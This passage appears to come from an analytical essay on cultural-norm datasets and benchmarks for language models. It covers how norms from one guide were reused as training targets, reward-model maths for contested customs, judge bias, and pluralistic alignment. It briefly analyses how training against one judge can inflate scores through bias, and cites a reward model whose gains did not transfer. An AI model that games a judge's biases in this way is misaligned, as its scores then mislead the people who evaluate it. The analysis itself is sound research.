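The generator had another advantage. For 407 of the 483 questions, its instructions were to identify the norms that the described behavior violated. The responder alone got no such hint. Real users seldom mention that they are breaking a norm, and noticing the violation is often the hardest part of the task.

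In the human check, few-shot prompting, which puts a few worked examples in the prompt, scored 2 points higher in coverage than the trained generator (95% interval from 14 points in favor of the examples to 10 points in favor of training). The judge, GPT-5.6-Luna, also preferred the few-shot version on the same 50 questions, by 80% to 70%, so the reversal probably reflects the small sample. The human check supports writing norms in a separate step, since the trained generator beat direct fine-tuning by 18 points in coverage (interval 7 to 30), but it gives no reason to prefer 1,290 training examples to three examples in a prompt.

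The same generator raised SafeWorld coverage by 13.5 to 36.4 points for all 14 responders that Zhang and colleagues tried. Small models gained the most. With the generator's help, a responder with 0.8 billion parameters matched the coverage of an unassisted one with 27 billion. On CultureBank's questions, however, coverage barely changed for the main responder (81.6% with the generator, 81.3% without), and the fine-tuned responder had higher faithfulness.

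Both measures reward answers that mention a norm, even when the user doesn't need it. In Zhang and colleagues' opening example, a user asks about sunscreen and the assisted model adds advice on culturally appropriate clothing, which could help a tourist but annoy a resident. In 76 of the test questions, drawn from one SafeWorld question type, the user already follows the local custom. Yin and colleagues didn't measure coverage for this type because a good answer need not mention the norm, but NORMCRAFT's scoring gives zero to an answer that helps the user without mentioning it.

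### How one guide's norms became training targets

NORMCRAFT and CRISP both use norms from the Cultural Atlas that were originally written as advice to Australians. The wording may change little, but each project uses the norms for a different purpose.

| Project | What it uses the norm for |
|---|---|
| Cultural Atlas | Advice to visitors, with qualifications |
| NormAd | Deciding whether a character's behavior is acceptable |
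| PACT | One of two options, opposite a personal preference |
| NORMCRAFT | The text that the norm generator should produce |
| CRISP | The standard for scoring a model's advice |

CRISP took its norms directly from NormAd. NORMCRAFT took its norms from PACT, which draws on two sources, NormAd and the Wikipedia-based CultureAtlas. Of NORMCRAFT's training examples, 519 derive from NormAd and 771 from CultureAtlas.

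Borah and colleagues wrote that PACT has no single ground truth. NORMCRAFT nevertheless kept only the norm-following option from each case and dropped the preference. Its prompt for Claude presented these statements as fixed and included the instruction "Do not re-extract, classify or fact-check them."

This reuse is partly defensible. A norm generator only has to report what people expect, and its report can be accurate even if ignoring the norm would be reasonable. The responder's instructions also include a warning that the norms may be incomplete or wrong. But the generator outputs no estimate of how many people hold the norm, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the system cannot resolve conflicting norms. They recommend that users be able to dispute a norm or decline advice based on it.

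The reuse may also have carried over mistakes. PACT's 6,640 norms include 815 that GPT-4o inferred for NormAd's "neutral" stories. NORMCRAFT removed 104 duplicates, leaving 6,536 norms, so at least 711 of the inferred ones remained. Zhang and colleagues don't report how many of these were among the 610 norms used for training.

Training and test data share sources, so the test results are less independent than they look. All 222 scenarios in NormCompass use norms from NormAd, which also supplied 44% of CRISP's original norms. No individual norm appears in both training and test data, but this doesn't remove errors common to the whole source. If the Cultural Atlas, which NormAd draws on, presents the manners of one region or generation as a whole country's, a model can learn that error in training and be marked correct for it in the test.

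### What the reward teaches when locals disagree

In PACT's human study, participants judging their own country rejected the documented norm as the appropriate choice about 31% of the time. Take a custom with exactly that division, and suppose that a reward model learns from residents' own preferences between an answer that follows the norm and one that doesn't. With d as the difference between the two scores, the average loss is

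−0.69 log σ(d) − 0.31 log σ(−d)

This is lowest when σ(d) = 0.69, so d = log(0.69 / 0.31) ≈ 0.8. If 99% of residents preferred the norm-following answer, d would be about 4.6. The reward model could therefore learn that one custom is more widely accepted than the other.

If a judge is given the reference norm and always prefers the answer that follows it, the loss is −log σ(d) for both customs and keeps falling as d grows. Training then pushes the reward model to favor the norm as strongly as it can, whether 69% or 99% of residents agree.

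Better labels would not be enough, because reinforcement learning can discard the information again. Suppose four of a model's eight answers follow the norm, four don't, and they are otherwise equally good. The advantage formula divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so the first four each get about +0.94 and the others about −0.94, whatever the size of the reward difference. Training therefore pushes the model toward the norm just as hard for the contested custom as for the nearly unanimous one. After enough training, the model would probably recommend the norm every time in both cases.

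A better target would be an answer that tells the user about the disagreement, for example that most hosts expect guests to accept coffee but many don't mind a refusal. Rewarding such an answer for accuracy requires data on how many residents hold each view, which neither NormAd nor the Cultural Atlas has. Qiu and colleagues avoided this problem in CASA by removing norms on which people within a country strongly disagreed. This makes the labels more reliable, but a model trained on the remaining norms would see no examples of contested ones.

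CRISP's scoring may even discourage appropriate caution. CRISP instructed GPT-5.6 Sol to give no more than 3 out of 5 to an answer that leaves a decisive requirement unresolved, and not to accept a suggestion to check local customs as a solution by itself. This prevents models from earning high scores with vague advice, but Scroope recommends that visitors to India check when they are unsure. A model trained on CRISP's reward might learn to guess the custom confidently instead of suggesting that the user check.

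### One model as teacher and examiner

GPT-5.6 Sol supplied the scores behind CRISP's reward model and also graded the trained models on NormCompass. Its score for an answer can be written as

score = quality + bias

where bias is whatever the judge favors for reasons other than quality, such as a confident tone. Training raises the sum, and the same judge then measures the sum again. If an answer's quality rises by 0.2 and its bias by 0.2, the test shows an improvement of 0.4.

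CRISP also reports training Qwen3-4B with Skywork, a general reward model. This raised the model's NormCompass score from 3.27 to 3.52 but lowered its score on CultureForest, a separate test, from 56.2 to 24.0. CRISP's own reward caused no such drop, which is good evidence that it taught something useful. Because the two scores can diverge this far, the CultureForest gains are still the better guide to how much it taught.

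SafeWorld has a similar weakness, since GPT-4-turbo wrote the guidelines and questions and also judged whether answers matched them. No person checked the laws, so an error by GPT-4-turbo could enter the reference and then count against a correct answer. NORMCRAFT is better protected because Claude wrote the training data and an OpenAI model graded the answers. Even so, on the 50 questions that people also scored, the OpenAI model put the fine-tuned responder's coverage at 64%, while the people put it at 55%.

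Human checks cover only what the annotators were asked to judge. Two people scored 100 responses for CRISP and agreed with GPT-5.6 Sol about as well as with each other. But both they and NORMCRAFT's annotators saw the reference norm. Their agreement shows that the model judges apply a given norm much as people do, but it doesn't show that residents accept the norm or would want the advice. SafeWorld came closer to testing this by having people from nine countries compare its trained model's answers with GPT-4o's. They preferred the trained model's answers more often, by 18 to 20 points, though the comparison used only 160 questions, or about 18 per country.

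## Whether local expectations can be a standard for what a model says and does

The main norm collections differ in where their norms came from, what counts as a correct answer and what happened to disagreement.

| Collection | Who supplied the norms | What counts as correct | What happens to disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry 101 | American crowd workers | The judgment in a worker's rule | Kept as several rules for one situation |
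| Commonsense Norm Bank (Delphi) | Five earlier collections, mainly Social Chemistry 101 | The recorded judgment, usually one person's | Mostly lost |
| NormBank | American crowd workers, with behaviors from GPT-3 | The worker's label for that context | Made conditional on the context |
| CultureBank | TikTok and Reddit comments | An answer that reflects the summarized comments | Stored as an agreement score |
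| NormAd | An Australian guide to customs, which GPT-4 turned into stories | The label that GPT-4 wrote the story to fit | Removed, with one answer per country |
| American everyday norms | 555 Americans | Their average rating | Averaged |
| Iranian Social Norms | A language model's drafts, which three Iranians edited | The majority label | Removed by vote |
| PACT | NormAd and Wikipedia, with preferences from GPT-4o | Nothing | Measured in a survey |
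| ScopeBench | Residents, earlier collections and human-rights texts | A label that at least two of three annotators accepted | Mostly removed |
| CRISP | NormAd and two quizzes | A model's score against a hidden norm | Not recorded |

AlKhamissi and colleagues class both Social Chemistry 101 and NormAd as benchmarks that treat culture as a set of shared preferences. They recommend recording dispute and dissent as data and allowing more than one correct answer. These changes would make the datasets better descriptions of what people think, but even with a perfect record of how many people in every town approve of each behavior, a developer would still have to decide what a model should do.

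### From "people expect it" to "you should do it"

Take the guest in Ukraine who is full and still has food on the plate. An argument that the guest should finish it needs at least three premises:

1. People in Ukraine expect dinner guests to finish the meal.
2. This host shares the expectation.
3. Guests should respect their hosts' wishes, at least when it costs them little.

Together these premises give the guest a reason to finish, though an allergy could outweigh it. The first two are factual, and a survey and a tactful question to the host could settle them. The third is about what people ought to do. No amount of data about Ukrainian dinners can establish it, because the data only cover what people do and think. Philosophers call this the gap between "is" and "ought", and usually credit the point to David Hume.

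The third premise is easy to miss because nearly everyone accepts it, but it is easier to see in the earlier example of honor killing. Where families expect such killings of one another, the first two premises can be just as true. But the third would have to be something like "relatives should do what other families expect of them", which is false if it covers killing. The two arguments have the same form, so an expectation alone can't make the advice about dinner good.

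People often have a reason to follow a norm because others may punish them if they don't, and this is useful to know. But that reason assumes the person should avoid the punishment, and a guest could reasonably decide to put up with a disappointed host. The argument also turns the norm into a warning about other people's reactions.

Local expectations are the right standard when a model states a norm or predicts what people would accept. Stating the norm requires only knowing what people there expect. Predicting what they would accept requires further facts, but neither task requires a claim about what they ought to do.

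Advice needs something like the third premise, but the user can often supply it. "If you'd like to please your host, finish the food" assumes only that the guest may have this aim. This becomes a problem when a model assumes the aim for the user. CRISP's reward model was trained to give higher scores to answers that fit a hidden norm, which builds that assumption into its scores for every user. The user's aims also can't justify everything. If a man asks how to meet his family's expectations by punishing his sister, he has supplied a premise, but his sister hasn't agreed to it.

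The user's wishes count for less when the standard applies to the model's own conduct, because that conduct affects other people. Using local expectations as the standard here also assumes that a norm for people covers software acting for a person, and that whoever runs the software should respect that norm. The first assumption is doubtful. In the experiments on splitting money, people judged a model's offers differently from a human's. Zhou and colleagues give the example of an AI-generated podcast in which a host mentions old films "your grandma might watch". A human presenter who said this would be drawing on shared experience to build rapport, but the software has no grandmother and no memory of watching films. They also cite research suggesting that people may want technology to understand their dialect without speaking it. People's expectations of one another are therefore weak evidence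 of what they expect of a model. Norms about models would be a better standard, but the collections in the table were not designed to record them.

Using local expectations to reach moral verdicts requires the strongest assumption, that whatever a group expects is right, at least for its members. If that were true, anyone who opposed a prevailing norm in their own society would be wrong until enough people changed their minds. Talat and colleagues' objection to Delphi therefore holds for this use. A weaker claim, that wide agreement is evidence about what is right, is plausible. But it makes local expectations only one input to moral reasoning, and another standard is needed to determine when they are mistaken.

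### Living together without agreeing

Defenders of norms can accept this gap and still argue that a model should usually follow local expectations. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets et al., 2024) gives the most developed argument of this kind. It starts from how norms work among people, and defines a norm by people's reactions rather than by their expectations, as Bicchieri does. A behavior is a norm when people across a large group conventionally approve of it, or disapprove of its absence. Each person learns from others' reactions what deserves disapproval and then reacts the same way, which adds to the precedent that the next person learns from. The norm can be quite arbitrary, because precedent is enough to keep it going.

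Leibo and colleagues argue that shared norms help people live together when they disagree about values. They reject the idea that humanity has a hidden common goal that an AI could discover and pursue. They contrast their view with a 2004 proposal by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, under which an AI would do what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and had grown up closer together. Leibo and colleagues think some disagreements would remain however much people learned and reflected, but that courts, legislatures and everyday manners hold societies together by preventing or settling conflicts. For instance, a custom of not discussing politics at dinner lets people with opposed politics eat together.

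This supplies a version of the missing premise, that people have reason to follow norms that keep the peace among those who disagree. It also explains why one set of manners for every model would be a mistake. Swearing may suit an app for comedy writers but not one for kindergarten teachers, and a comedy app for a religiously conservative country would need different limits from one for a secular country. Leibo and colleagues propose that communities and app developers adapt copies of a shared base model to their own norms, while the base model's provider remains responsible for fundamental safety, ethical and legal safeguards.

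The argument is persuasive for manners, where going along is usually a small sacrifice. It is weaker for norms that keep the peace by disadvantaging somebody. The researchers recognize this. They write that there is "no neat mapping" between what is appropriate and what is morally good, and point out that people once considered slavery appropriate and that a norm against political talk can hide how unpopular an authoritarian government is. The safeguards in the base model must therefore rest on some standard other than local appropriateness. Under this plan, a few companies would set the limits within which everyone else's norms apply, and the dispute over which norms are universal would move to those companies.

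The theory also suggests that collections of norm statements are incomplete in a way that better annotation can't fix. Leibo and colleagues distinguish explicit norms, which people can put into words as rules, from implicit ones, such as how close to stand in conversation. People recognize violations of an implicit norm but have no agreed wording for it, so a dataset of sentences can hold only explicit norms. The researchers would instead have models learn from a community's ongoing feedback, including signs of approval and disapproval.

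That might capture more, but feedback can mislead too. In a study they cite, social media users who received more likes and reposts for expressing disapproval went on to express more of it. A model that learned from such reactions might overestimate how strict a community is.

### Standards for an assistant's role

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues mainly against the common view that an AI system should satisfy people's preferences. It proposes that each system should instead meet standards that suit its social role, and that the people affected should agree on those standards through negotiation. A self-driving car, for example, should follow the rules of the road. A general assistant should live up to the ideal of a good assistant, which the paper sketches while leaving society to decide the final content.

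Their good assistant does not presume to know what the user wants. When a choice is hard, it helps the person make an informed decision without pretending to know which option is best. It also considers other people, and may refuse a request to harm them. If asked about the dinner in Ukraine, it would explain that hosts generally expect guests to finish, perhaps suggest a polite way to stop early, and leave the decision to the guest. The local norm is information the guest needs, but the standard for assistants determines what the assistant does with it.

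This distinction seems right to me as a matter of division of labor, and it exposes a confusion in some of the training projects.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that people who rate answers for training usually judge whether an answer meets a criterion, such as being helpful or harmless, and seldom report their own wishes. CRISP's criterion is whether the advice fits the local norm, which is closer to a standard for guests than for assistants.

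The people affected may never agree on a standard. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues offer several replies to this difficulty. Developers could use standards that people would accept if they did negotiate. Where a system hardly affects anyone but its user, different groups can run different systems. And people may find it easier to agree on a few rules for conduct than on a ranking of every possible outcome.

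The second reply works well for private advice about manners. The first is less reassuring, because somebody has to work out what people would have agreed to, and their own views could easily shape the answer. A survey of what hosts and guests want from an assistant would be better evidence than a hypothetical agreement or a list of table manners.

### Unjust norms

Both proposals have to deal with norms that treat some people badly. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that many social norms are oppressive and can shape what people want, so a user's acceptance of a norm doesn't show that it serves them. Asking the majority may not help, because a model trained on annotators' judgments won't avoid a form of discrimination that most of them don't notice. The researchers suggest giving more weight to the people the harm would affect most, who also tend to know more about it.

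Human-rights law offers a firmer limit, but it mostly applies to severe cases. Leibo and colleagues cite research finding that women are asked to do necessary but unrewarding tasks at work more often than men, and more often volunteer for them and agree to do them. If a woman asks whether she should take the minutes again, a model could accurately report that her colleagues expect it, and no treaty forbids her from doing it. Good advice would add that the expectation is unfair if it falls mainly on women, and would help her decline if she wants to.

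NormAd tried to leave unjust norms out of its collection. That makes sense if a model will act on the norms or be rewarded for following them, but it is a poor choice if the model will report what people expect. A woman planning to work abroad, for example, needs to know about discriminatory expectations before she arrives.

### Norms that change

*Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* covers twenty years in which everyday norms became more permissive overall, but less permissive toward the most vulgar and inconsiderate behavior. The researchers explain differences between societies by how much weight people give to care and liberty compared with loyalty, authority and purity. They expected economic development to shift that balance toward care and liberty over time.

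Because norms moved in both directions, researchers can't update an old collection by making every judgment slightly more lenient. They have to ask people again. Occasional surveys can probably track many manners, which change over decades, but Leibo and colleagues point to mask-wearing during the COVID-19 pandemic as a norm that took hold quickly. They also describe how an old norm can collapse. Many people may dislike it but stay silent because objecting seems risky. Once a few stop complying and face little trouble, others see that the risk has fallen and join them.

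A model trained on an outdated norm could slow that process if its answers give each person who doubts the norm the impression that everyone else still follows it. The size of this effect is unknown, but a widely used model gives the same answer to far more people than any etiquette guide does. Zhou and colleagues found that 12% of the 57 papers they reviewed listed static data as a limitation. They suggest studying conversations in which people enforce or contest a norm, which could reveal change earlier than a list of settled customs.

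Leibo and colleagues note that legislatures have rules for changing laws, but nobody has the authority to amend a proverb, so proverbs rarely change. A norm statement in a published dataset is more like a proverb in this respect. Dating each statement, running regular surveys and letting residents submit corrections would make the statements easier to revise, but developers would also need to retrain their models or let them look up the current version.

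### Norms that people misjudge

A norm can also rest on a mistake about what others think. In Saudi Arabia, husbands have typically had the final say over whether their wives take a job. Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, found that the vast majority of young married men there privately supported women working outside the home but substantially underestimated how many similar men agreed, even among neighbors and others from their own social setting.

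The researchers then told a randomly chosen group of men how much support there really was. These men became more willing to help their wives look for work, even though helping had a cost. Months later, their wives were more likely to have applied and interviewed for jobs outside the home. Random assignment makes this good evidence that the mistaken belief was holding some couples back. In a separate recruitment experiment, the researchers gave women the same kind of information. *Surprising insights from a global study on perceptions of gender norms* (2023) reports that these women became more likely to take higher-paying jobs.

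*Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, a later survey of students at King Saud University in Riyadh, largely replicated the underestimation among both men and women. But the pattern differed markedly for three questions about how women's employment affects the family. Support for women working therefore involves more than one opinion, and a norm statement about it can depend heavily on the wording of the question.

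The Saudi result means that two careful surveys for a norm collection could produce opposite labels. Suppose that 80% of men approve of women working, but most men think that most others disapprove. A survey of personal opinions would yield "acceptable", while a survey asking what most others think would yield "unacceptable". Paying people to match the most common answer, as Niszczota and Antoniou did, wouldn't correct the misperception, because participants could all earn the bonus by repeating it.

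Both labels describe something real, because even a mistaken expectation can sustain a norm. A model should therefore say that many men expect disapproval but that most privately approve. Saying "People there disapprove" would be false and could help the misperception persist.

The experiment also suggests that reporting a norm is not neutral. The men received only a description of other men's opinions, and some of them changed what they did. Accuracy is still the right standard for a report, but a developer who chooses which accurate fact a model mentions is also choosing which behavior to encourage. Correcting a misperception can do harm if people have been overestimating support for something good. A sensible default is for the model to tell users both what people think and what they believe others think, wherever surveys have measured both.

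### Three ways to answer when people disagree

Correcting misperceptions won't remove real disagreement. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, describe three possible targets for a model when people disagree. The model can present the range of reasonable answers, follow a chosen perspective, or reproduce the distribution of answers in a population. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a system may pursue more than one of these goals, but that each requires its own kind of evidence.

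Suppose 60% of people in some country think it's rude for a guest to refuse coffee and 40% think a polite refusal is fine. A visitor who doesn't drink coffee asks a model, "Would it be rude to say no?"

A model could present the range of local views, which Sorensen and colleagues call Overton pluralism, after the political science term for the range of views the public finds acceptable. For example, the model would say that many hosts would consider a guest's refusal rude but many others wouldn't mind. To find the range, researchers could survey residents, group similar answers and keep the groups with enough support.

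This suits the visitor well, but "reasonable" has to be defined carefully. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if a significant part of the population agrees with it. They allow further restrictions, such as for safety. Filtering answers this way is appropriate for moral advice, but in a report of local opinion it could hide an unjust view that the visitor is likely to meet. The report could also create false balance, because "some people mind and some don't" would be true even if the split were 95 to 5. The researchers suggest stating how much support each answer has, but most norm collections lack the data for this.

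Models that give several perspectives are becoming easier to build. An earlier system combined a base model with several models trained for particular communities, then used another model to summarize their answers. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes training a single small model to give several perspectives directly.

**Following a chosen group.** In steerable pluralism, the model answers from a perspective someone has specified. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes adapting models to particular cultures as a popular use of this approach. NormAd tests steerable pluralism with a country as the chosen group.

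In the coffee example, naming the country doesn't settle the question, because its residents disagree. Sorensen and colleagues anticipate this and suggest presenting a range of views within the group. A narrower group might help. If the visitor says that the host is 80 and lives in a small village, the model could change its answer to "yes, probably". But a changed answer isn't necessarily a faithful one, as *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* emphasizes. Without evidence about what older villagers think, the model might just be applying a stereotype. Choosing a group also requires judging whose view matters. The host's view matters for the visitor's coffee question, but the visitor's would matter for a question about the visitor's own religious duties.

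**Matching the distribution.** A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as people in the reference population do:

P_M(y | x, g) ≈ P_H(y | x, g)

Here x is the question, y is an answer and g is the population. P_M is the probability that the model gives that answer, and P_H is the share of people in g who give it. If asked repeatedly, the model would say "yes, it's rude" 60% of the time and "no, it's fine" 40% of the time.

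That is useful for simulating a survey but bad for advising a visitor. If hosts are as divided as everyone else, the chance that the model's answer matches a randomly chosen host's opinion is

0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52

A model that always answered "yes" would match 60% of hosts. Telling the visitor about the 60–40 split is better than giving a single answer, because the visitor can then consider how much a mistake would matter or find out what this host thinks. Sorensen and colleagues also warn that a model matching a population would express common harmful opinions as often as people do.

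The split is only an estimate. The 90-society survey averaged about 54 ratings for each combination of behavior, situation and society. If 60% of 54 randomly chosen residents called the refusal rude, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 47% to 73%, so the survey couldn't establish which view the majority held. The data are therefore too imprecise to justify training a model to reproduce exactly 60%.

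Leibo and colleagues doubt that one model should aim to represent everyone, and they think the problem becomes much less pressing if people can choose among many systems with different norms. That may work for a community's own comedy app, but it doesn't settle which norms apply when people from different communities meet. They hold that once one person's customized AI deals with someone else, the group's norms determine what is appropriate. But when the visitor's assistant writes to the host to decline the coffee, the two may belong to different groups, and the host's own neighbors disagree about whether declining is rude.
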